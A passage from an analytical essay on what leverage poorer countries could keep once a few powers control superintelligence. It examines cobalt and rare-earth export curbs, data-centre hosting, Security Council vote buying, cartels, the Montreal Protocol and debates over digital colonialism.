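The Democratic Republic of Congo had an even larger share of its market, producing about three-quarters of the world's mined cobalt, a metal used in batteries. It suspended exports in February 2025, when the price had fallen to about $21,000 a tonne, and in October replaced the suspension with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027. By the start of 2026 the price had risen to $56,414, according to Investing News Network's *DRC Reinstates Export Ban to Boost Cobalt Prices* (2026). It later fell, from an average of about $55,900 in June 2026 to about $33,500 in late November, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). Congo suspended exports again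 on 30 November, after the announcement alone had lifted futures by a third.

It is unclear whether Congo came out ahead. It shipped 61,441 tons in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same period of 2024, according to Miningmx's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). To earn as much from 42% of the volume, it needs a price about 2.4 times as high, or roughly $50,000 instead of $21,000. The price exceeded that in June but not in November. This comparison is rough because Congo mostly exports cobalt hydroxide, which sells for less than the metal. Congo can also still sell what it held back. But the consultancy CRU, cited in Miningmx's *Congo to claw back unused cobalt quotas*, estimated that miners had stockpiled more than 200,000 tons since 2024. Buyers know about this stockpile, which equals about two years of quotas.

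High prices also helped Congo's competitors. Indonesia produces cobalt as a by-product of nickel, and its output could rise from about 38,000 tonnes in 2025 to about 67,000 in 2027, according to S&P Global's *Congo's export quotas squeeze cobalt supply as Indonesia's ramps up* (2025). Battery makers can recycle cobalt or switch to designs without it. Bénin Web TV's *RDC : les quotas congolais maintiennent le marché du cobalt sous tension* (2026) reported that the Cobalt Institute, an industry body, had warned that demand could collapse around 2027 if Congo restricted supply too much.

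The mining companies could also wait, because they dig up Congolese cobalt together with copper, which they can still export. Semafor's *DR Congo's cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026) reported that extracting cobalt added so little to the Chinese firm CMOC's costs that it planned to produce up to 120,000 tonnes in 2026, although it could export only 31,200.

China has shown how much leverage a mineral can give a country that also processes it. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and other products. In October it announced much wider controls that also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The International Energy Agency estimated that the full controls could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, according to [Re]Group's *Ore and Order*. Within weeks, Xi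 Jinping and Donald Trump reached a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended several tariffs, including a planned extra tariff of 100%, Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) reported. China has since extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, but the April licence requirements are still in force, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes.

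No poorer state has won anything comparable with a mineral in recent years. Rare earths clearly gave China leverage, but so did its huge market and its ability to retaliate with tariffs. China's advantage is in refining rare earths, which are not especially rare in the ground. Exame puts its share of world refining capacity at about 70%, while Global Rift puts it above 90%. China also holds nearly three-quarters of the more than one million mining patents filed between 1990 and 2023, according to [Re]Group's *School of Rock*.

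These cases support the World Bank's point about processing. *AI's Political Impact* concludes that raw materials and data are rarely enough to rebalance developing countries' dependence on the major AI powers, and adds that companies can't always extract a known deposit at a profit. Building processing capacity takes money that many governments can't raise. Only one in three African projects to process minerals locally has the financing it needs, according to research cited in DT Next's *Can AI mineral rush fuel just green shift?*.

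Superintelligence might change this by making the know-how easy to obtain. Congo could then refine its own cobalt with less help from China, but Finland or Texas could refine it too. If any country could do it, refining would no longer be a chokepoint, and the countries with the ore would gain at China's expense. They would gain much less from rare earths, which many countries have, than from cobalt.

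### Sites and electricity for data centres

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht suggests that a country could offer American developers sites, electricity, funding or simply political tolerance for data centres in exchange for access to the frontier AI that those centres run. The developers are short of all four at home. Leicht expects the United States to keep its side of the bargain, because breaking it would mean giving up computing power that American firms had already paid for.

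He has middle powers in mind, and he thinks low- and middle-income countries usually lack strategically vital assets. Some do have cheap power, though. Paraguay has far more hydroelectricity than it uses, and Kenya gets much of its electricity from underground steam.

Poorer states struggle to bargain with land and electricity because many places have both, so a developer can play them off against each other before it builds. *AI's Political Impact* notes that a commercial developer that meets resistance in one country can move to another. Residents have resisted data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and in Brazil and Mexico. A government that gives in to residents loses the project but only delays the developer.

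The balance should shift toward the host government once the building is up. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described how governments offered mining and oil companies generous terms to attract them, then raised taxes or took over the business once the companies had sunk their money into the projects. Chile did this to American copper companies in the 1960s and 1970s.

A data centre gives its host country less leverage than a copper mine does. Its owner can move the work over the network to another site if it has spare capacity there. The site also loses importance quickly as world computing capacity grows, unless the owner keeps adding chips. A government that seized the building would have machines it couldn't replace and might not have a working copy of the model.

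Hosts may therefore do best by asking for a share of the computing power from the start. Imran Khalid warns in a Mail & Guardian column that otherwise their grids and water systems will support foreign data processing while their own people get little of the benefit. The best time to ask is while developers badly need electricity, because superintelligent AI would presumably find ways to generate more of it in places its owners already control.

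### Data and customers

Poorer countries produce a great deal of data that AI developers have not yet used. *AI's Political Impact* explains that this gives these countries little leverage because the data are scattered across government agencies and informal businesses, and divided among dozens or hundreds of language communities, many of them too small to justify a specialised model. A developer in California might never notice if the government of a small country withheld its land records.

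Data also differ from copper in that the buyer can keep a copy, so a government that hands over twenty years of hospital records can't threaten to withhold them the following year. It can withhold new records, which matter for tracking an epidemic or a harvest, and American demands for health data in exchange for aid suggest that some of these data are valuable. No one knows how much data superintelligence would need. It might need less than today's systems because it could learn far more from each record, or it might need more because it had so many uses for detailed local knowledge.

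Customers are a better asset, at least for large countries. More than 80% of the world's people live in developing countries, and *AI's Political Impact* points out that each country that adopts a power's technology makes that technology cheaper to supply and helps the power set global standards. OpenAI valued Indian users enough to offer them a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, starting in November 2025.

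Brazil has used access to its market to make a foreign company obey its courts. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked X, Elon Musk's social network, which had refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Musk denounced the judge, but within six weeks X had blocked the accounts, paid its fines and named a representative. Uganda had less leverage because Facebook could do without its market. The government blocked Facebook in January 2021 after the company removed accounts linked to it, and the block was still in place four years later.

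After Brazil's victory, Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2025. His letter complained about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies and the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. Many developing countries are exposed to this kind of retaliation because they rely heavily on a single major economy to buy their exports. Latin America, for example, sends a disproportionate share of its goods to the United States. But in November Trump removed the extra tariffs on Brazilian coffee and beef, which had become expensive in American shops, so Brazil's coffee exports gave it some protection that its internet users had not.

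In a world with superintelligence, a country's market would be worth what its people could pay. Low-income countries already account for less than 1% of world output, and their people would have even less to spend if machines took over their export work. A controlling power might still court these countries for influence while it had a rival. Without one, most small countries would be in Uganda's position, and India's bargaining power would depend on how much of its income it kept.

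### If thinking is cheap and copper is not

By contrast, Gopaldas (2026), in *The paradox of abundance in an age of scarcity*, argues that AI is concentrating demand on physical assets such as electricity and critical minerals, many of which are in Africa. Superintelligence would take this much further. If thinking and labour cost almost nothing, whatever remained scarce, such as land, should become more valuable.

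Whether this follows depends on how easily other things can replace resources. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If resources become 1% more expensive relative to everything else, producers use about σ% less of them relative to everything else. Let R be resources and X everything else, including labour, machines and ideas. A standard production function with a resource weight of 0.1 is

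Y = [0.1 × R^ρ + 0.9 × X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

In a competitive market, the share of income that goes to the owners of resources is

0.1 × R^ρ / (0.1 × R^ρ + 0.9 × X^ρ)

Suppose the resource share starts at 10%, and superintelligence raises X from 1 to 10 while R stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the share rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 53%. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the share falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × √10), or about 3%.

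With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy is like a building industry that suddenly has ten times as many bricklayers but no more bricks. Output grows only about fivefold, and builders bid up the price of bricks until most of the gain goes to brick owners. With an elasticity of 2, the bricklayers find ways to build with fewer bricks, so output grows nearly ninefold and bricks become a minor expense.

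The last column of the table shows what happens to leverage in the same model. It gives the share of income that the other countries would lose if poorer states owned 30% of the resources and withheld all of them at once.

| Elasticity | X | Output | Resource share of income | Total income of resource owners | Loss to others if poorer states withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 | 1.1% |
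| 0.5 | 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 2.77 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 10 | 8.7 | 3% | 0.29 | 0.09% |

If resources are hard to replace, poorer states become much richer and their threat to withhold those resources becomes nearly three times as strong. If resources are easy to replace, the owners' income still almost triples because the whole economy is so much bigger, but withholding the resources hardly hurts anyone else. A country could therefore earn much more from its copper while losing its bargaining power.

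Nobody knows the right elasticity, and it surely varies by resource. It is probably low for energy and land as a whole, since software can't replace food. It is higher for any one metal, as cobalt-free batteries show. A large share of one metal therefore gives a state much less bargaining power than a large share of all resources, and most poorer states with any mineral power are known for one or two metals.

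The elasticity also isn't fixed. Finding substitutes takes research, which superintelligence would be good at. Before the First World War, Chile supplied most of the nitrate the world used for fertiliser and explosives, and taxes on it provided about half of the government's revenue. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen in the air. BASF opened a factory using his process in 1913, and within about twenty years synthetic nitrogen had ruined the Chilean industry. A superintelligence might find the next such process in weeks, but using it would still require building factories.

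New mines also take more than 16 years on average, according to the International Energy Agency. [Re]Group breaks this down into 12 years of exploration and feasibility studies and four to five of construction. AI should speed up exploration and studies a good deal and construction less, at least until there are capable robots. It could also make low-grade ore at home or metal on the seabed worth extracting. But better exploration won't necessarily favour rich countries. KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI to search for ore, is developing a big copper deposit in Zambia.

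A poorer state with the right mineral would probably have strong leverage for some years after superintelligence arrived, while the owners of the superintelligence were building as fast as they could, and less after they had found substitutes. Poorer states would do best if growth ran into general limits on energy and materials, but even then much of the benefit would go to the United States, Canada, Australia and Russia, which have enormous resources of their own.

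### Valuable things that others can take

In the first case in the table, other countries' annual bill for the poorer states' resources rises from 3% of world output to about 16%. A controlling power with a superhuman army might then consider taking the resources by force instead of paying. Force becomes part of its outside option, so it will never pay more than force would cost.

This worry applies even without superintelligence. Hendrix and Bazilian (2025) argue in *Raw Power* that economic nationalism in advanced economies and the return of territorial conquest are bad signs for poorer countries rich in critical minerals. Conquest becomes more profitable as wealth shifts from people to resources, because skilled workers can flee an invader or work badly for him, while a copper deposit stays where it is.

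Eastern Congo shows how minerals can attract both enemies and friends. In 2024 rebels backed by Rwanda captured the mines at Rubaya, one of the world's main sources of tantalum ore. Congo wanted American help and had minerals to offer. In December 2025 it signed an agreement that gives American investors priority in bidding for designated mining projects, according to ABC Color's *La RDC activa la suspensión de exportaciones de cobalto* (2026). Congo got Washington's attention, which few countries that poor can get. In exchange, it gave up some of its freedom to choose between American and Chinese buyers, and that freedom would have got it a better price.

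Resources can also bring protection. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States led a coalition that drove it out the following year, largely because so many countries cared who controlled the Gulf's oil. This protection depends on rival powers each preferring to see a mine in local hands rather than in the other's, so it fails if they agree to divide the mines or if only one power is left. Even then, an invader might find it easier to buy ore than to guard a mine against saboteurs. But superintelligence and robots would make guarding it cheaper, so poorer states shouldn't rely on this deterrent.

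### Pooling minerals and markets

Several countries might be able to threaten more together than one could alone. *AI's Political Impact* recommends that developing countries form coalitions to increase their bargaining power, and they could build these around minerals, markets or both. A coalition might also give them more say over AI rules. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report on extreme AI risks by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, observes that most existing rules focus on supply, meaning the developers and the companies that run the infrastructure. Countries that only buy AI or supply its raw materials could use their combined purchases and exports to press for rules of their own.

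The economics of a producers' group, or cartel, explain both the appeal and the usual outcome. A cut in exports raises the group's revenue only if the price rises by a larger percentage than the volume falls. That happens when the elasticity of demand for the group's own output, E, is below 1:

E = (d + (1 − s) × f) / s

Here s is the group's share of world supply, d is how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and f is how strongly other producers expand. Suppose that in the first year d is 0.3 and f is 0.5. A country with 30% of supply has an E of about 2.2, so a cut costs it money. Two such countries acting together have 60% and an E of about 0.8, so a cut pays. Suppose that after some years, once buyers have redesigned their products and new mines have opened, d is 0.8 and f is 1.5. The pair's E is then about 2.3, and the cut loses money again. These values are illustrative,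 but superintelligence would tend to raise both d and f, and to do so sooner.

Oil is the best evidence that cartels can work. In 1973 and 1974 the exporters in OPEC roughly quadrupled the price, and kept it high for a decade. Buyers then burned less oil, new fields opened in Alaska and the North Sea, and the price collapsed in 1986. Copper exporters had less success. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire formed their own council in 1967 and announced export cuts in 1974 and 1975, but the price stayed low, and Chile soon resumed expanding production. Jamaica introduced a levy in 1974 that raised its revenue from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, several times over. The aluminium companies responded by getting more of their ore from Guinea, Australia and Brazil.

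Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's review *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse almost at once and some survive for decades. Five years of leverage could matter a lot if they came while the controlling powers were racing to build. Congo and Indonesia together mine most of the world's cobalt, so they could try to form a cartel. Indonesia would have to give up what it now gains whenever Congo holds back supply.

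Using minerals to demand AI access or safety rules, rather than a higher price, would be harder still. Arab oil exporters tried something like this in October 1973, when they embargoed the United States over its support for Israel. Japan and several European governments moved towards the Arab position within weeks. The United States put more effort into Middle East diplomacy but did not abandon Israel, and the exporters lifted the embargo in March 1974 without the full withdrawal from occupied land they had demanded. The countries that gave way had little oil of their own, which suggests that a minerals embargo might move Germany or Japan more than it would move a controlling power.

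Mineral buyers are organising too. In early 2026 the United States brought together ministers from more than 50 countries and proposed a minerals trading bloc with price floors, alongside a stockpile called Project Vault (Phar, 2026, *A new front line in 21st-century geoeconomics*). Price floors would help poorer states that mine, but a stockpile would help buyers withstand an embargo. Pax Silica, which India and the Philippines have joined, also makes a common front among poorer states less likely, because it ties minerals and access to chips to political alignment, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute.

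Pooling markets has a better record than pooling minerals. Since the late 1970s, countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines together through the Pan American Health Organization, and many pay much less than they would alone. A buyers' group is easier to hold together because members save money by staying in. A common rule for AI products might work the same way, since a developer would rather meet one standard for forty countries than forty standards.

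But vaccine makers want to sell to these countries, and they have competitors. A group that demanded costly safety rules from the only supplier of superintelligence would have to be willing to go without it. The supplier could also offer early access to the first member that dropped the demand, which would be very tempting to a finance minister in a country with a debt crisis.

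## Votes, alliances and consent as sources of leverage

Besides raw materials and manufactured goods, a poorer state can withhold its vote at the United Nations, permission to land aircraft or its signature on a treaty. These seem to be its safest leverage because a machine can't supply them, although a nation that controls superintelligence may still stop needing them.

Writers on AI and power use "vote" to mean both governments voting in international bodies and citizens electing the governments that tax and regulate AI developers. Poorer states have most of the votes in the UN General Assembly, but their citizens cannot vote in American elections.

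### What a Security Council vote is worth

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise war. Its five permanent members can veto resolutions, and ten other countries serve two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the American aid developing countries got while on the Council with what they got at other times between 1946 and 2001, allowing for worldwide and regional changes in aid. A seat raised a country's aid by 59%, or about $16 million a year.

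That average just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the timing of the aid is stronger evidence. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they can't arrange to be on the Council during a crisis. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. In the quietest third of years, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest third, they got nearly 170% more, worth about $45 million. Aid also rose in the year a country won its seat and fell back soon after it left, which would be odd if donors had simply become more aware of its needs.

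A Council seat had less effect on aid from the UN itself. That aid rose by 8%, which could easily be chance. But the children's agency UNICEF, which has always had an American head, gave Council members 63% more in the busiest years.

None of this proves that the money changed any votes, because, as Kuziemko and Werker acknowledge, nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to proof, using 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 Council decisions. In years when temporary members voted with the United States every time, they got 42% more American aid than countries off the Council, and 51% more in loans from both the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Members that voted differently from the United States even once got no significant increase from any of the three.

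The results barely changed when Dreher and colleagues controlled for how each country had voted in the General Assembly the year before. This control matters because a country that is becoming friendlier to Washington might both vote with it and get more aid, even if it isn't trading votes for aid. The World Bank result is the weakest, since the difference between loyal and disloyal members could be due to chance.

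The United States also seems to choose how it pays. Its allies got direct aid, while less friendly countries got IMF and World Bank loans, which American voters are less likely to notice. Washington can also cut aid as punishment, as it did after Yemen refused to authorise force against Iraq. Yemen suffered further losses when Saudi Arabia acted against Yemeni migrant workers.

On paper, these votes are hardly worth buying. A resolution needs nine votes, including no veto from a permanent member. Imagine that the 15 members come out in favour one after another, in random order, and call a member decisive if its support is what makes the resolution pass. A temporary member is decisive only if all five permanent members and exactly three temporary ones are already in favour. The chance of that is

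C(9,3) × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.19%

where C(9,3) is the number of ways to pick the three from the other nine temporary members. For a permanent member the chance is 19.6%.

The United States pays for votes anyway, partly because it wants more than the minimum needed to pass a resolution. According to research that Dreher and colleagues cite, a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. American voters like to see other countries agree with their government, so Ecuador's vote has some value in Washington.

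These sums are small, though, and would not buy much access to superintelligence. Developing countries in Kuziemko and Werker's data were on the Council about 6% of the time, so $16 million for each year in office averages out to about $1 million a year overall.

Other votes and offices also have some value. The General Assembly elects the temporary members of the Security Council, and *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (Uzonyi, 2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win. Ordinary members may therefore be getting something for their votes, although generous donors also tend to be rich and well connected. China pays for influence too. The chairs of the African Union and of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, rotate among members. *Strategies of a Rising Power* (Chen, 2025) uses this rotation and finds that governments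 that took the chair got seven times more in commitments from Chinese government agencies than other members did.

### Bases, borders and rival patrons

A country's location can be worth much more than its vote. In February 2009 Kyrgyzstan announced it would close the American air base at Manas, which supplied the war in Afghanistan, on the same day Russia promised it about $2 billion in loans and aid. By June the United States had agreed to raise the rent from $17.4 million a year to $60 million, and the base stayed open. Kyrgyzstan kept the money Russia had already paid. The Americans left in 2014, when they were winding down the war and no longer needed Manas.

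States can get even more money for controlling their borders. In 2016 the European Union promised €6 billion for refugees in Turkey, and Turkey agreed to stop people crossing to Greece. As with Morocco and Ceuta, Turkey's leverage came from bordering somewhere rich.

Kyrgyzstan benefited from Manas because two powers wanted its favour at once. Many poorer states sought the same advantage during the Cold War through non-alignment, the policy of joining neither the American nor the Soviet bloc. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union eventually helped pay instead. India got help with steelworks from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain in the same decade. Tanzania's president Julius Nyerere was a leading figure in the non-aligned movement, yet Dreher and colleagues report that American aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million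 to $116 million when it joined the Security Council in 1975. Tanzania voted for every resolution that the United States supported.

Neutral states still had to be careful. India relied on American wheat in the mid-1960s, and President Lyndon Johnson released it a little at a time, partly because he resented Indian criticism of the Vietnam War. The Soviet Union had no comparable grain surplus to offer instead.

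A simple auction explains both cases. Suppose a country's friendship is worth 10 to one power and 6 to its rival. The first power has to offer a little over 6 to win. If the rival falls behind and can offer only 1, the first power can win with a little over 1, even though it still values the friendship at 10. A neutral state's leverage therefore depends on what the second-highest bidder can offer, and India had almost no other bidder to turn to for wheat.

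After the Cold War ended, most poorer countries no longer had two superpowers competing for their support. Between 1992 and 1997, aid from rich donors fell from 0.33% of their combined national income to 0.22%. Budget deficits in Europe and elsewhere account for some of the fall, so the full drop overstates how much aid had depended on the rivalry.

### Elections and taxes in the developers' country

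Some people in San Francisco worry that AI will turn most Americans into a permanent underclass. Leicht thinks Americans are better protected than almost anyone else, because their government could tax or expropriate AI companies, or forbid them to automate certain jobs. This gives the companies a reason to support concessions to worried voters. The government can also tax AI profits and spend the revenue on people who have lost work.

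These protections don't extend to people in other countries. A senator might lose her seat if AI closed every call centre in Arizona, but she wouldn't lose it over closures in Manila. The Philippine government can't tax the American profits of the company responsible, and it has no say over which customers get computing power when it is scarce. Leicht therefore fears that whole countries, rather than classes within them, could end up on a permanent periphery.

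A country can tax what a foreign company earns from the country's residents, and several have introduced digital services taxes to do so. But collecting the money may take leverage. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. A poorer country such as Kenya would find it hard to hold out against a company that controlled superintelligence, given how quickly Canada gave way.

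Foreigners can also appeal to voters in the rich country. In the late 1990s the Jubilee 2000 campaign, which many churches supported, pressed rich governments to cancel poor countries' debts. In 1999 the leaders of the large industrial democracies agreed to expand debt relief, and dozens of countries eventually benefited. American and British voters could vote against their governments on behalf of Zambians, who had no vote there. Such appeals give poor countries some influence, but only while voters sympathize with them.

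If Drago and Laine are right about the intelligence curse, even American voters may lose the protection that voting gives them. If those voters came to matter less, foreign governments would lose some leverage too, because their UN votes are valuable partly for their effect on American public opinion. China, the other likely controlling power, has no competitive national elections.

### Consent with a price

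Sometimes a group of countries can't solve a problem unless others agree to help. Poorer states have used this to get money and a share in decisions, most successfully over the ozone layer.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India refused to join without help paying for substitutes. Both had huge populations that were just starting to buy refrigerators, so their future production could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. Chlorofluorocarbons released in one country destroy ozone over others, so no rich country could protect the ozone above its own territory by acting alone.

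In London in 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries would contribute $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. Both joined within two years. The United States at first opposed new money but agreed on condition that the fund set no precedent for other treaties. Developing countries got half the seats on the committee that runs the fund, which has since paid for more than $4 billion of work.

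China and India had something to lose by staying out, because the Protocol restricted members' trade in these chemicals with non-members. But the rich countries had more to lose, and the payment was tiny compared with the cost of extra skin cancers. Small states such as Fiji, which could never have threatened the ozone layer, also benefited, because they could draw on a fund that existed largely because of India's size.

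Indonesia got results by withholding flu virus samples. Countries had long sent such samples free of charge to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed them on to vaccine companies. By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It then announced that it had stopped sending samples, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine without the country's permission. Indonesians probably could not have afforded the vaccine.

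The refusal mattered because flu viruses keep changing. Without recent samples from the country with the most deaths, scientists might have missed the start of a pandemic, and companies might have made a vaccine against the wrong strain. It was also dangerous, not least for Indonesians. After four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted a framework in 2011 under which companies contribute more. Those that use the laboratory network together pay about $28 million a year, half its running costs, and sign contracts that commit many of them to supply part of their vaccine to the WHO in a pandemic.

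Indonesia's leverage depended on the disease. When a different flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009, scientists first found it in Mexico and California, so Indonesia had nothing to withhold. Rich countries had already reserved most of the early vaccine.

In both cases, the refusing country could do harm by not cooperating, and nobody else could supply what it withheld. Superintelligence could weaken either condition. If a superintelligence had found a cheap, harmless refrigerant in 1987, China and India would have switched without being paid. A system that could design one vaccine for every strain of flu would not need Indonesia's latest sample. But new technologies may also create problems that need every country's agreement to solve. A ban on superintelligence might need such agreement, if developers could escape it by moving to a country that had not signed.

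### Alignment without threats

So far, governments have received something in return for their cooperation. A heavily dependent government may cooperate for nothing, especially if, as *AI's Political Impact* warns, its dependence in trade, defence and finance adds up.

The Cartagena Protocol lets countries restrict imports of genetically modified crops even when the science is uncertain. Governments tended to side with the European Union or the United States on it, depending on which they were closer to. Ties to Europe also influenced Zambia in 2002, when it turned away American maize during a food shortage because some of it was genetically modified. Its government said it was worried about health, but it also feared losing farm exports to Europe, even though European officials had not threatened to stop buying.

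The chapter's other example, Pax Silica, had 14 signatories at the time: Australia, Finland, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Their defence ties with the United States can be fairly loose, since base access, a defence pact or just a framework agreement for cooperation counts as one.

India and the Philippines are the only poorer states on that list, so it is weak evidence about other poorer states. A better test would follow countries whose dependence changed for reasons unrelated to AI and see whether their choices changed too. That could separate the effect of dependence from the effect of shared interests.

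By contrast, Kazakhstan, which borders China, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and in July became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with 29 signatories, according to Jansatta's *AI की वैश्विक होड़ में भारत की चुनौती* (2026). Around the same time it signed data-centre agreements worth about $10 billion with partners linked to American companies. India joined Pax Silica in February but was not a founder of the Chinese body. Some dependent governments can evidently deal with both sides, at least while both are still recruiting.

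### With one dominant power

If only one country controlled superintelligence, foreign bases would probably lose much of their value. The United States kept bombers in Morocco in the 1950s because they could not easily reach the Soviet Union from home. In 1959 it agreed to leave by the end of 1963, partly because Morocco wanted it out and partly because long-range bombers and missiles were making the bases less useful. Superintelligence should produce better aircraft, satellites and drones, and robots could do much of the work of troops now stationed at foreign bases. A few sites, such as those overlooking a narrow strait, might keep their value because of geography.

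The dominant power might also care less about foreign approval. Even without superintelligence, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after failing to win enough Security Council support for a resolution authorising the invasion. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, despite an offer of about $6 billion in grants and large loans. The refusal forced the Americans to change their plans, but the invasion went ahead within three weeks. A war fought by machines would kill fewer Americans, so a president would need foreign votes less to reassure the public.

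The opposing view is that even very strong powers need people to cooperate. The Prothom Alo column *এআই সাম্রাজ্য* ("AI Empire") argues that most empires failed because they ran out of resources, popular consent or the loyalty of elites, not because an enemy defeated them. British India fits this argument well. In the 1930s, little more than a thousand senior civil servants, many of them Indian, ran a country of well over 300 million people. They relied on Indian clerks, police and soldiers, and Mahatma Gandhi's campaigns worked by asking Indians to stop cooperating.

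Superintelligent machines could do the work of clerks, police and eventually soldiers. A dominant power could then run a port or a mine in a country whose people refused to help. It might still prefer consent, because its own citizens disliked coercion or because willing partners were more pleasant to deal with. Poorer states would then depend on that power's values, which they could do little to influence.

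### With two rivals

Two rivals with superintelligence would have more reason to court other countries, if only to keep them from siding with the other. The Solomon Islands signed a security pact with China in April 2022. The United States, which had had no embassy there since 1993, reopened one less than a year later because it didn't want a Chinese base in the South Pacific, not because it needed trade with the Solomons.

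Competition over AI already works partly this way. The technology writer Mehran Gul says in Hindustan Times' *The AI rationale is shifting, to cost and trust* (2026) that China is presenting itself as the more reliable supplier after the United States restricted foreign access to leading models. He expects countries to mix American and Chinese technology. They also face growing pressure to choose, according to Sinica Podcast's *The U.S. Wants Global South Countries to Reject Chinese AI. Will They?*, although its notes add that a strict division between the two countries' systems would be hard to enforce.

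Poorer states would gain most from rival powers bidding for their support if the weaker rival could still make a serious offer. If China had superintelligence but a small fraction of America's computing power, it might have little to spare for Zambia. Rivals that no longer needed poorer states' bases, votes or customers would also not bid much for them, however bitterly they competed over everything else. A country with leverage today may therefore want to use it early. Leicht suggests that hosts of military bases could secure a stable deal for AI access now, without building data centres in exchange.

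A country can also get a better offer without getting a say in the rules. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) warns that other countries could lose influence over how AI is governed if Washington and Beijing treat it mainly as a race between themselves. The Cold War provides a precedent. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for clients across Asia and Africa, yet they submitted identical drafts of a treaty to stop other countries getting nuclear weapons. The other countries won some changes, including a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament, but those powers still have nuclear weapons nearly sixty years later.

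## What "digital colonialism" means and whether it fits

Critics of the technology industry use the term "digital colonialism" for a world in which a few countries own the technology and everyone else accepts their terms. They argue that foreign control of a country's digital infrastructure, data and AI reproduces the extraction and subordination of colonial rule. The comparison is popular. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian lists five prominent books on technology since 2022 with "empire" or "empires" in the title.

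The term "digital colonialism" fits awkwardly, however, with the argument that poorer states would lose their leverage. Colonial powers wanted things from their colonies, such as rubber, cotton and soldiers. If superintelligence left poorer states with nothing that other countries wanted, those countries would have no reason to colonise them.

### Owning the infrastructure and taking the data

In *Digital colonialism*, Kwet (2019) argued that American companies dominate poorer countries by controlling the software, hardware and networks those countries run on. This control lets the companies charge rent and watch their users. In a later essay with the same main title, Kwet adds that this control keeps the Global South in "permanent dependency".

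Kwet's main example is South African schools. At the time of the later essay, Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments. It had also proposed collecting data on pupils during their school years, and into adulthood if they kept their Microsoft accounts. Schools could once avoid this kind of dependence by using free software, which anyone may inspect and change. Kwet argues that cloud computing removed that option, because a school can't change a program that runs on a company's servers, whatever the licence allows.

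Couldry and Mejias focus more on what companies take, both in *Data colonialism* (2018) and in their book *The Costs of Connection* (2019). According to a review published by LSE, they define data colonialism as the appropriation of human life so that companies can continuously extract data from it. They compare the terms and conditions that people accept with one click to the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read aloud to indigenous Americans in a language they didn't understand. It demanded that the listeners submit to Spain and the Church.

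The two accounts disagree about who the victims are. Kwet describes an American empire over the Global South, which would not include a teacher in Ohio. Couldry and Mejias would count her as colonised, whether the company taking her data is American or Chinese. The accounts also imply different remedies. A South African cloud company would solve much of the problem Kwet describes, but if it collected the same data on pupils as an American company, it would do little about the one that concerns Couldry and Mejias.

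Kwet's version is more useful for thinking about bargaining between states. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) takes from this literature only the view that unequal access to AI will last and that competition won't quickly remove it. That view doesn't depend on any claim about empire.

### The older argument about dependency

Both accounts draw heavily on dependency theory, which Latin American economists and sociologists developed after the Second World War. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued in 1949 that poor countries on the "periphery" lose out by selling raw materials to an industrial "centre". Using British trade figures, he calculated that by the late 1930s a given amount of raw materials bought only about two-thirds as many manufactured goods as it had in the 1870s.

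His explanation was that workers and firms in rich countries keep the gains from better technology as higher wages and profits, but where plenty of people are looking for plantation work, better technology mostly makes the crop cheaper for foreign buyers. Later economists found that his figures exaggerated the decline, partly because British import prices included shipping, which had become much cheaper.

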